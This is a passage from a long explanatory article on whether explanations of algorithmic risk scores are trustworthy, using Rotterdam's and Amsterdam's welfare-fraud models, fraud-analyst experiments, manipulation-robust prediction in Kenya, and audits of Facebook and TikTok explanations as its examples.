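The reporters also turned the profile of a typical 30-year-old man, step by step, into that of "Sara", an invented single mother. The man ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, where 30,000th is the riskiest, and Sara ranked above 28,700, well inside the riskiest 10%.

| Change | Places moved | Rise in score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male | 4,542 | 0.41 |
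| Two children | 2,134 | 0.22 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 0.45 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 0.48 |

The article gives the places but not the last column, which can be calculated from how the reporters made the ranking. They had no real list of scores, so they drew 30,000 random ones from a bell curve with the mean and spread that the city supplied. Most people on a bell curve are near the middle, where a small rise in score moves someone past many others. Converting the places back into scores shows that money problems raised Sara's score the most, even though they moved her the fewest places.

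The figures also depend on the order of the changes. Four changes can be made in 24 orders, and the article shows only one, which corresponds to a single row in a table of Shapley values. If the reporters had changed Sara's gender last, its effect might have been quite different.

### Measuring an interaction

Two variables *interact* when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Decision trees produce interactions easily. In an invented example, the tree's first question is whether the recipient is a woman. For women, the next question is whether they have children, and the tree returns 0.4 if they do and 0.1 if they don't. For men, the next question is whether they have passed a Dutch exam, and the tree returns 0 if they have and 0.3 if they haven't. Being a woman lowers the number from 0.3 to 0.1 for a childless person who hasn't passed the exam, but raises it from 0 to 0.4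 for a parent who has, so no single figure for the effect of gender is right for both people.

Lighthouse Reports published enough data to calculate one real interaction. Being a woman added 0.018 to the average score among people with children and 0.022 among people without. The difference, a tiny −0.004, is the interaction between gender and parenthood. But it is an average over thousands of people, so larger effects in opposite directions could have canceled out.

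The 315 variables form 49,455 possible pairs and 5,159,805 possible groups of three. Before the final rescaling, variables can interact only if they appear in the same tree. A tree with nine questions can contain at most 36 pairs, so 500 trees can contain at most 18,000, which is still too many for anyone to read in an explanation.

Software can instead rank the pairs for one person by the *Shapley interaction index*. It extends the Shapley value from single features to pairs:

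$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr]$$

The symbols mean the same as in the formula for Shapley values. The bracket measures how much more features $i$ and $j$ add to a group $S$ together than separately, and the fraction weights the groups so that the result is an average. The index is positive when the two features strengthen each other and negative when they overlap or work against each other.

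### A feature with a value of zero that decides the outcome

Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed a rule with three inputs to show what single values can miss:

$$\text{score}=A_1+A_2-2A_1A_2-A_3\,(A_1+A_2-3A_1A_2)$$

Each input is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the system flags anyone with a score of at least 1. The score is 1 if only $A_1$ is present, if only $A_2$ is present, or if all three inputs are present. Otherwise it is 0.

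A person with all three inputs has a score of 1. If $A_3$ is added first, the score doesn't change. If it is added second, the score falls from 1 to 0, and if it is added last, the score rises from 0 to 1. Each case occurs in two of the six possible orders, so the Shapley value of $A_3$ is 0. The other two inputs get 0.5 each. Yet the person would not be flagged if any one of the three inputs were absent, so the zero does not mean that $A_3$ is irrelevant.

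The interaction index does better. For $A_1$ and $A_3$, the bracket is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1 when $A_2$ is absent and 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 when it is present. Each case has a weight of one half, so the index is 0.5. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones that have the same Shapley values. The first of the simpler rules is the one used for the invented loan application at the start.

| The system flags a person if | Shapley values | Index for $A_1, A_2$ | Index for $A_1, A_3$ | Index for $A_2, A_3$ | Single removals that reverse the flag |
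|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $A_1$ or $A_2$ |
| The score above is at least 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $A_1$, $A_2$ or $A_3$ |

The index distinguishes the three rules, but it is an average, so it would also have been 0 if the brackets for $A_1$ and $A_3$ had been −1 and 1. A complete account would also need a figure for every group of three variables, and in Rotterdam's trees for groups of up to nine. It would be hard to read, because an official might make sense of an interaction between gender and children, but would be unlikely to make sense of one between language code 0, an empty comment field and the number of emails sent to the city.

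The counterfactual explanations in the last column of the table are much easier to use. But Rotterdam investigated the people at the top of a ranking, so whether a change would have spared someone an investigation also depended on everyone else's scores.

### How far attributions can be trusted

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem shown by the three-input rule is general for methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output for a set of comparison cases. It is *linear* if, in a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, every feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both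 properties.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model behaves when one feature changes a little, for example whether the output rises or falls. She sees only the attribution. *Specificity* and *sensitivity* here are her guaranteed rates of correct answers when one or the other possibility is true. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, whatever rule she uses to read the attribution,

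$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already achieves this limit, with a rate of 0.5 for each. Always answering "rises" also achieves it, with rates of 1 and 0.

An invented model with a single feature shows why. A recipient has lived at her address for 100 days and the comparison person for 1,000. The model gives her a risk of 0.6 and the comparison person 0.4, so by completeness the feature's attribution must be 0.2. Between 100 and 1,000 days, the risk might fall steadily, or it might rise to 0.7 at 200 days and then fall to 0.4. The attribution is 0.2 in both cases, but next month her risk will be lower in the first case and higher in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model has both.

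The proof requires that some comparison cases lie outside the small range the user asks about, and that the family of models be flexible enough to bend freely there. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second requirement, but linear models do not. Rotterdam's model doesn't strictly meet it either, because the proof uses functions made of connected straight pieces and a tree's output changes in steps. But a few trees would be enough to build the address example.

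The theorem is a worst-case result that covers every model a network could represent, including many that no training run would produce. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that real training might leave useful regularities, so they also tested neural networks trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients still performed close to guessing when predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

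Sarpong and Commey's point that an attribution only splits up one output is a fair defence of the mathematics, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues grant that importance weights were not designed to explain decisions. But people use the values to predict the effect of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on the results.

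Other researchers still use attribution but apply it to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, but it also has a positive result for group attributions. For the three-input rule, the group of all three inputs would correctly get a value of 1, but this doesn't show that removing any one input is enough to change the result.

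Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model many times with changed inputs. Lighthouse Reports did this when it scored its altered copies of the records. This required access to the model, which the people on Rotterdam's list did not have. Government-backed auditors found in 2021 that citizens could not even tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a companion story at the Pulitzer Center.

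### Amsterdam's additive model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems by building a simpler model. Its system, Smart Check, predicted which new welfare applications deserved investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the model's 15 features, which included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out proxies for them such as postcodes.

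Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of additive model. In its basic form, such a model gives each feature its own curve and adds up their heights:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_{15}(x_{15})$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability, $\beta_0$ is a starting value and $f_1$ is the curve for the first feature. Training uses boosted trees, as in Rotterdam, but each tree contains only one feature, so software can merge all the trees for that feature into a single curve. A developer can also allow interactions between a few chosen pairs of features. With 15 features, there are only 105 possible pairs.

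Suppose an applicant starts at −0.2. Her addresses add 0.5, her earlier benefits add 0.3, her assets subtract 0.1 and everything else adds nothing. The sum is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 62%. Smart Check flagged applications with a probability above 56%, which corresponds to a sum of about 0.24. Anyone with the list of contributions can subtract one to see whether she would still have been flagged without it. The sum would be 0 without her addresses and 0.2 without her earlier benefits, so she would not have been flagged in either case.

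A feature's contribution still doesn't show whether the curve rises or falls. The address example above had only one feature, so the same ambiguity can arise in an additive model. But in an additive model, the reader can look at the curve and see how another month at the same address would change the score.

A short list of features also made it easier for outsiders to take part. Amsterdam consulted a council of 15 members, including welfare recipients and their advocates. The city reduced the number of variables and dropped age in response to their objections, although the council opposed the project as a whole. Amsterdam later gave journalists several versions of the model, and they created a hypothetical applicant to see how the system would score her.

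### Why Amsterdam stopped anyway

The first version of Smart Check was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Nationality was not a feature, so no curve could have shown this directly. The city discovered it by having staff review the flagged applications and then comparing the errors across groups, which required information about applicants that the model did not use.

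The direction of the bias depended on the measure. According to figures that Lighthouse Reports published, the first version of the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. But 39.6% of the Dutch applicants it flagged were innocent, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reweighted past cases by the person's nationality and the outcome, then retrained the model, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

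The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had but was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

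Lighthouse Reports considers the excess of flags easy to explain. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The cut-off was therefore probably too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, even with full access to the model. A curve shows how the model scores somebody with many addresses, but not which groups tend to have many addresses or whose applications will contain errors this summer.

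Members of the project team wanted another year to improve the system. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found such bias very difficult to justify. The register lists the system as out of use, but an entry last changed in September 2025 still contains the claim that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally. The pilot compared Smart Check with caseworkers, not with a more complex model, so it does not show whether the additive design reduced accuracy. Amsterdam returned to its caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, according to the city's analysis.

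## Payment-fraud alerts: whether explanations help analysts, and what must stay secret

Online shops also use risk scores to choose which cases to review, but their staff have only about a minute for each. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, describe a large online retailer whose model gave every purchase a score from 0 to 1,000. Software approved the 82% of purchases that scored below 500 and rejected the 3% that scored above 617. Fraud analysts reviewed the purchases in between, along with some that other rules had picked out.

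An explanation of the score might help an analyst decide whether a payment is fraudulent, or help a customer complain about a blocked purchase, but it might also help a thief get past the model next time.

### What the models take in

The retailer's analysts could see the billing and delivery addresses, the goods, the type and location of the device, and the history of the card or account. The model used 111 engineered features, such as the time since the last transaction, which developers had computed from records like these. Some companies use far more. Sift, which scores people's trustworthiness for firms such as Airbnb and OkCupid, tracks 16,000 factors.

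Fraud models can also use *behavioural biometrics*, measurements of how somebody types, swipes or moves a mouse. For example, software can record when each key is pressed and released, then calculate the pauses between keys. Suppose a customer's pauses usually average 180 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 20, and today they average 120. The feature's value is then −3. An analyst will understand "typed much faster than usual" but can't tell whether a thief was typing or the customer was in a hurry. The customer can't easily dispute the number either, because she has never measured her own typing.

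### Four hundred pages and 28 components

In 2019 the reporter Kashmir Hill asked Sift for her file, a few months after another journalist had written that Sift had no file it could produce on request. Hill's file ran to more than 400 pages, according to her *New York Times* article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted. The extract in beSpacific's *I Got Access to My Secret Consumer Score* says the file included every message she had sent to Airbnb hosts, years of restaurant deliveries, and each time she had opened a cryptocurrency app on her phone. Many entries also gave details of the device and its IP address.

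Hill could use these entries to check whether Sift's records about her were correct. But the entries list only raw events. The entry for an order of chicken tikka masala doesn't show which of the 16,000 factors the order affected, or whether it made her look more or less trustworthy. A customer turned away by a shop would have to guess which of the 400 pages mattered.

A well-known public dataset contains 284,807 card payments that Europeans made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. According to its description on the data-sharing site OpenML, the publishers could not release the original features for confidentiality reasons, so they released 28 principal components, labelled V1 to V28, and left only the time and the amount in their original form.

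Anyone can train a model on this data and compute Shapley values for it, but an analyst would learn nothing from being told that V14 contributed most to an alert. Researchers converted components back to the original features with Facebook Likes, but outsiders can't do that here because they don't have the original table. The dataset can therefore be used to test whether an explanation method is faithful, but not whether its explanations help the people who review alerts.

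### Testing explanations on working analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help fraud analysts. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, and they had access to a retailer's live model, a variant of a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Three professional analysts who already used the system reviewed past purchases with model scores in the uncertain middle range and accepted or declined each one.

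For the first 200 purchases, the analysts saw only the data. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the last 900, they saw the score and an explanation, with 300 purchases for each of three methods: LIME, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, and TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a purchase down each tree and credits every question with the change it makes to the tree's average output.

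All three methods produced the same kind of list, showing the six features with the largest contributions. The researchers had translated the feature names into plain language and converted the values into familiar units, such as days instead of seconds. The list showed features that raised the risk in red and features that lowered it in green.

| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Genuine purchases declined | Seconds per decision |
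|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

Half of the purchases in the sample were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, hardly better than guessing. Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but none of the differences in accuracy between the score alone and the score with an explanation was statistically significant.

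The methods also gave different reasons for the same alert. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their six features, SHAP and LIME 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter 23.5%. LIME used just 34 of the 111 features across all its explanations, and one feature appeared in nearly 90% of them. An analyst who reads almost the same reason on every alert can't learn much from it, and Jesus and colleagues suggest this may be why the analysts liked LIME least.

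### The same analysts, a more realistic test

Amarasinghe and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first experiment, repeated it with the same retailer and the same three analysts. They changed the share of fraud to 15%, the actual rate among purchases that the analysts reviewed. They also let analysts escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They used 500 purchases for each condition and added two conditions with sham explanations, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

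They also replaced accuracy as the main measure, because it counts a $10 mistake the same as a $1,000 one and a blocked customer the same as a successful thief. Their measure is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. With the values they chose, it comes to

$$\text{loss}=\frac{0.8\,B+3\,F}{4\,G}$$

where $B$ is the value of the genuine purchases that analysts blocked, $F$ is the value of the frauds they let through, and $G$ is the value of all genuine purchases. The 4 stands for the sale itself plus the customer's future purchases, which the researchers put at three times as much. A blocked customer has a 50% chance of giving up on the sale and a 10% chance of never coming back, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the price. A missed fraud costs three times the price, which covers the goods, the card company's fees and the risk of attracting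 more thieves. The researchers based these values on sales data and on what the analysts told them, and some are rough guesses.

If all purchases cost the same, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time and lose the retailer 3 × 15 / (4 × 85), or about 13% of its possible revenue. The results show why that comparison matters:

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Seconds per decision | Escalated |
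|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

The analysts were right less often than someone who approved everything would have been, but they lost less money because they caught some of the frauds. LIME has both the highest accuracy and the highest loss in the table.

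None of the real explanations significantly changed lost revenue or accuracy compared with the score alone. They slowed the analysts down, significantly for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. Sham explanations led to decisions about as good as the real ones did, so the analysts apparently got little from the explanations' content.

The times include ten minutes that the researchers added for every escalated purchase. With the score, analysts escalated 2.2% of purchases instead of 5.9%, which saves an average of 22 seconds per purchase. That is most of the 28 seconds the score appears to save, so its main effect was to make analysts less likely to ask for help. With SHAP, about 6 of the 16 extra seconds come from escalations and the other 10 from reading.

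Explanations made the analysts more confident in their decisions. The analysts said they were sure 12% of the time with data only, 24% with the score, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. They also rated the sham explanations clearly lower than the real ones, but their decisions were no worse with the sham ones. The analysts' opinions alone would have suggested that explanations helped.

### Why the two experiments disagree

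Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier study, by Jesus and colleagues, attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations. But Jesus and colleagues reported that this gain was not significant compared with the score alone, so the two experiments differ less on explanations than they seem to. They differ more on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points in the first experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the second.

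Part of the reason may be the artificially high share of fraud in the first experiment. Half the purchases were fraudulent, whereas the analysts were used to about one in seven. They still approved most purchases, so they missed most of the frauds. If the score made them more confident in approving, it would have done the most harm in that sample.

The arithmetic effect of the change in the fraud rate can't by itself explain the reversal, though. If half of the purchases in the second experiment had been fraudulent, and analysts had caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of genuine purchases, their accuracy would have been about 65% with data only, 69% with the score, and 64% to 65% with the real explanations. The score would still have helped, and the explanations would have looked harmful. Either the analysts behaved differently in the two experiments or chance played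 a part. With only 200 purchases, an accuracy of 51% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points in each direction.

In both experiments, the analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, from least information to most. In the second, they saw SHAP explanations first and sham explanations last, and by then they may have learned to ignore the list. The sample of three analysts was very small, although no others were available for this work. They received no feedback on their mistakes during the experiment, so they might still learn to use explanations over several months.

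The second experiment is the better guide to this job because its purchases, choices and costs were closer to the real ones. It doesn't show that explanations are useless for fraud detection in general, because the analysts saw only cases where the model was unsure. A list of reasons for an uncertain score may not help an expert much when the expert is looking at the same data.

### Explanations that fit the work

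In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the lists sometimes pointed them to parts of the data worth checking. One stopped reading the lists when they made no sense, while another checked every value. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the data and compare with their own or their team's past decisions. They also wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been on earlier purchases, and one asked for all the important information on one screen, without scrolling.

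Showing the raw events behind a feature would meet the first of these wishes. The display could replace "number of cards used on this device: 6" with a list of the six payments and their times and amounts, much like the log entries that helped the security analysts looking for infected computers. The retailer's analysts already had most of the raw data on the page, so the benefit would be finding it faster.

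A display could also match an alert to a known type of fraud. Suppose that an alert has these contributions, in points of risk:

| Feature | Contribution | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Device not seen before | 12 | Account takeover |
| Password changed today | 9 | Account takeover |
| New delivery address | 7 | Account takeover |
| Several small payments this hour | 2 | Testing a stolen card |
| Customer for six years | −8 | None |

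Adding up the contributions gives 28 points for "account takeover" and 2 for "testing a stolen card". This gives the analyst a hypothesis to check next. But the model predicted only fraud, and whoever drew up the groups named the type. A loyal customer who has bought a new phone and is sending a present to her sister fits the same pattern. The display should therefore also show the −8 contribution, which is not part of any pattern and lowers her fraud score.

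Similar past cases would let analysts compare an alert with earlier decisions. The child-abuse screeners rejected this type of explanation because of their profession's rules, but fraud analysts have no such objection and asked for something close to it. The evidence for using similar cases is thin. Jesus and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, which used similar cases for fraud alerts, as an example of research that simulates the human user. The two experiments with the retailer's analysts included none of these alternatives, so the case for them rests mainly on interviews with three people.

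A language model could turn any of these displays into a paragraph. Given the table above, it might write, "Someone has probably taken over this account, since the password was changed today on a device we have not seen before." A program can check whether each feature mentioned in the text is in the table, whether the text is right about that feature raising or lowering the risk, and whether any large contribution is missing. This text would fail the last check because it omits the customer's six years with the shop. The claim of an account takeover is harder to check because it doesn't appear in any row of the table.

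Passing every check would only show that the text matches the attributions. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than a quarter of their reasons for the same alert, so a language model could accurately describe each list and produce two quite different paragraphs. Fluent text might also raise analysts' confidence further, but that would be a poor reason to adopt it. Analysts were most confident with LIME, which also led to the largest losses, although the difference in losses could be due to chance.

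### When people know what the score rewards

Companies keep fraud models secret because people change their behaviour once they know what a model scores. A thief who learns that new devices raise the risk score can wait before using one. Whether a device is new then becomes less useful for distinguishing thieves from customers, even though the model hasn't changed. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

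The loss is hard to measure in fraud because researchers can't easily recruit fraudsters for experiments. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured it in Kenya for a related use of behavioural signals. Lenders there decide how much to lend people partly from how they use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. The researchers built an app that recorded participants' phone use and paid them according to what it predicted about them. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports 1,557 participants.

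The design is set out in the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), also titled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. Adults in Nairobi installed the app and received a new, randomly chosen challenge each week:

- In some weeks they got 50 shillings for taking part and had no reason to change anything. These weeks showed their natural behaviour.
- In other weeks the app paid for a single behaviour, for example 3 shillings for every text sent in the evening, up to 1,000 shillings. The rate varied at random, and some participants lost money for each action instead. These weeks showed how easily people could change each behaviour.
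- Later, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner. Some participants learned nothing more. Others saw the complete formula in plain language, such as 5 shillings more for every ten calls and 1 shilling less for every ten texts, with sliders for trying out different amounts.

The average weekly payment was about $4.80, the size of a typical phone-based loan in Kenya. Nobody who had seen the formula for a trait later received a secret challenge about that trait.

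Disclosing the formula reduced the performance of standard rules by 23%, but it reduced the performance of rules the researchers had designed to withstand manipulation by only 9.3%. The standard errors are 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, respectively. The estimates also differ between versions of the paper. They were 23% and about 8% in the 2020 version, and 17% and 6% in Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*. In every version, the manipulation-resistant rules lost less than half as much performance as the standard ones.

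### How a rule can anticipate manipulation

The researchers assumed that each extra action is more of a nuisance than the last. If a rule pays $\beta$ cents for each action, a person keeps adding actions until the next one is more trouble than it earns. If the nuisance grows by $c$ cents with each action, the person stops after $\beta/c$ extra actions. From the experiment, the researchers estimated $c$ at 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A payment of one cent each would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only about two extra calls.

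If everybody added 29 texts, the rule could subtract 29 cents from every payment and lose no information. The harm comes from people adding different numbers of texts. Suppose a low earner normally sends 20 texts a week and a high earner sends 40. If the low earner is good with phones and adds 50, while the high earner adds 5, their totals are 70 and 45, and the app classifies each as the other.

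A standard learning algorithm fits its rule to people's natural behaviour $x_i$. The researchers' algorithm fits the rule to the behaviour that the rule itself will cause. For a single behaviour, it chooses the constant $\alpha$ and the weight $\beta$ that make the average of

$$\bigl(y_i-\alpha-\beta\,(x_i+\beta/c_i)\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible, where $y_i$ is the right payment for person $i$. Since a large weight on a cheap behaviour causes a large distortion, the algorithm shifts weight towards behaviours that are harder to fake. Receiving calls is harder to fake than making them, for example, and the variation in the length of someone's calls is harder to fake than the average.

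For the rule that predicts income, the appendix gives the typical error that the researchers' own model of behaviour predicts, in dollars per payment:

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.57 | 3.88 |
| Robust, with costs from a survey | 3.58 | 3.64 |
| Robust, with costs from the experiment | 3.58 | 3.59 |

The robust rules perform very slightly worse while everything stays secret, but clearly better after disclosure. Asking people how they would respond to payments gives about four fifths of the benefit, even though their answers greatly overstated how hard it is to send more texts. These results are predictions, and the 9.3% loss the researchers observed across their robust rules suggests that real participants get around a formula in ways the model does not predict.

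The result probably understates the danger for fraud detection. The participants were ordinary people playing for a few dollars, while professional thieves can automate their attempts, share what they learn and earn far more from each success. A fraud team would also find it hard to measure the thieves' costs. But the Kenyan participants saw the whole formula before they acted, and a customer who asks why a shop blocked her purchase needs much less information.

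### The customer whom the shop blocks by mistake

Her claim is stronger than the word "fraud" suggests. In the second retail experiment, 58% of the purchases that analysts rejected with the help of the score were genuine, compared with 69% when they had only the data. Many of these mistakes were reasonable for the retailer. Given its costs, it loses as much on average by approving a purchase with a 21% chance of fraud as by rejecting it, so it does better to reject anything riskier, even though nearly four in five customers at that level are honest. The formula counts a blocked customer only as lost revenue and leaves out the trouble the rejection causes her, such as not getting an item she needed that day.

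A shop can tell a customer some of the reasons for a fraud alert at little risk. If she learns that her billing address didn't match the bank's record, she can correct it, and a thief with a stolen card may well have guessed that reason already. The exact number of days after which a device counts as familiar would help the thief more. But somebody who makes hundreds of attempts can work out much of the rule even from minor reasons. This is an argument for giving details only to customers who have proved who they are, and for letting an auditor or court see the rest, as European law already allows when a company claims a trade secret.

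Many blocked customers need a chance to show that they made the purchase more than they need a list of features. Escalation gives them that chance, because the senior analyst may contact them to ask whether they made it. Escalation reveals nothing about the model, but it takes about ten minutes, and the analysts used it less than half as often once they could see the score.

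## Advertising and video feeds: checking the reasons that platforms give

Unlike the retailer, which showed its explanations only to its own analysts, social media companies give theirs to the public. Users can open a short explanation of why they were shown an advert on Facebook or a video on TikTok. The decision draws on far more behavioural signals than the text has room for, so the company chooses which to mention, and users can't see what it left out. Outside researchers can't look inside the ranking systems either, but they can buy an advert, or run an account and control everything it does, and then compare the company's explanation with what they know to be true.

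### Adverts with known targeting

*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) describes three steps by which an advert reaches a Facebook user. Facebook infers attributes of the user, such as an interest in electronic music. An advertiser picks the attributes its audience should have. Facebook then runs auctions to match adverts to users. Some of the attributes were sensitive. Of 230 million US users, advertisers could target 179 million by political attributes and 74 million by financial ones.

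Facebook's explanations under "Why am I seeing this ad?" dealt mainly with the audience the advertiser had chosen. In a typical one, Facebook told the user that the computer maker Acer wanted to reach people interested in electronic music, and that Facebook inferred these interests from activity such as clicking on adverts. Facebook did not say which clicks it had used, so the user could not check the inference.

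The researchers first collected 26,000 adverts with their explanations from 35 users over five months. This showed them what explanations looked like, but not which attributes the advertisers had chosen. So they completed 96 experiments in which they placed their own adverts, aimed them at users whose explanations they could collect, and compared the explanations with the attributes they had chosen.

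When researchers targeted an ad at people interested in both instant messaging and mobile phones, the ad's explanation mentioned only instant messaging. Explanations never showed more than one attribute. The choice depended on the attribute's type, with demographic attributes ahead of interests and interests ahead of behaviours, and on how many users had it, with the most common attribute shown.

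This rule tends to pick the least informative attribute. Suppose an advertiser targets people who are interested in both music and payday loans, and that of 230 million users, 115 million have the first interest and 2.3 million the second. Facebook would tell a targeted user about her interest in music, which half of all users share, rather than her interest in payday loans, which only 1% share. Andreou and colleagues point out that a malicious advertiser can hide a sensitive or discriminatory attribute by adding a popular one. If nearly everyone has the popular attribute, adding it hardly changes who sees the advert. According to Quartz, Facebook replied that it aims to catch such advertisers when it reviews adverts before publication. Even if it catches all of them, the user in the example still won't learn that an honest advertiser targeted her interest in payday loans.

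The explanation she gets is technically correct. The advertiser required both interests, so the interest in music is a valid counterfactual explanation. The interest in payday loans is another, and, as with Likes, the company can choose which one to show.

Andreou and colleagues do not count incompleteness as a fault in itself, because a short explanation may be more useful than a full one. But they call an explanation incorrect if it names an attribute that the advertiser did not choose, and misleading if it suggests that the advertiser may have chosen such an attribute. Facebook's explanations were misleading in this sense because they always gave a location as a possible further reason, although the researchers had specified none. For audiences built with data from the broker Acxiom, the explanation named Acxiom but not the attribute, which might have been income or home ownership.

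Researchers can now check some targeting without buying adverts. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to keep a public archive of adverts that shows whether advertisers targeted particular groups, and how. In December 2025 TikTok made binding commitments to show the targeting options advertisers selected, along with the gender, age group and country of the people reached, according to Mondaq's *The EU Raises The Bar On Ad Transparency*. Such an archive can reveal a hidden attribute, but not why the platform assigned it to a particular person.

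### "You commented on similar videos"

In a video feed, the platform predicts what each user will watch. There are no advertiser's choices to serve as the explanation, so any reason the platform gives has to come from that prediction or from a simpler substitute for it.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated accounts to test the reasons TikTok gives for recommending videos. Because they controlled the accounts, they knew everything each one had done. They compared TikTok's explanations for many videos with the accounts' behaviour and with data about the videos. One account had never written a comment, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account.

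The 34% covers only one false reason, and the method detects only impossible reasons. If a user has written three comments, the same sentence might be true, but neither she nor a researcher could tell whether those comments had any effect, because that would require running TikTok's model with and without them. A reason that refers to comments nobody wrote suggests that the software behind the explanations works separately from the model that ranks videos, but outsiders can't confirm this.

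Other reasons were true but generic. The explanations always included some that had nothing to do with the user, such as "This video is popular in your country". That reason would apply equally well to everyone else in the country and to every other popular video, so it doesn't help explain why this user got this video.

The figure may be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform reproduced poorly and that their findings held only for a short time. Other platforms often gave no explanation to audit. *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (2025) reports that X explained adverts but not posts or suggested accounts. Instagram explained adverts, posts and its Explore page, but not its short videos, and it gave all users the same basic kind of text.

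### What a reader can learn from X's code

If a platform published its ranking program, outsiders would not have to rely on its explanations. Twitter (now X) published code for its feed in March 2023 and the code of a redesigned system in January 2026.

The newsletter helloai describes the 2023 code as a sprawl of separate services with hundreds of hand-made features. It also cites the old system's weights for users' reactions, including about −369 for a report and +75 for a reply that the post's author responded to. From these weights, a reader could work out that one expected report cancelled out almost five expected replies of that kind.

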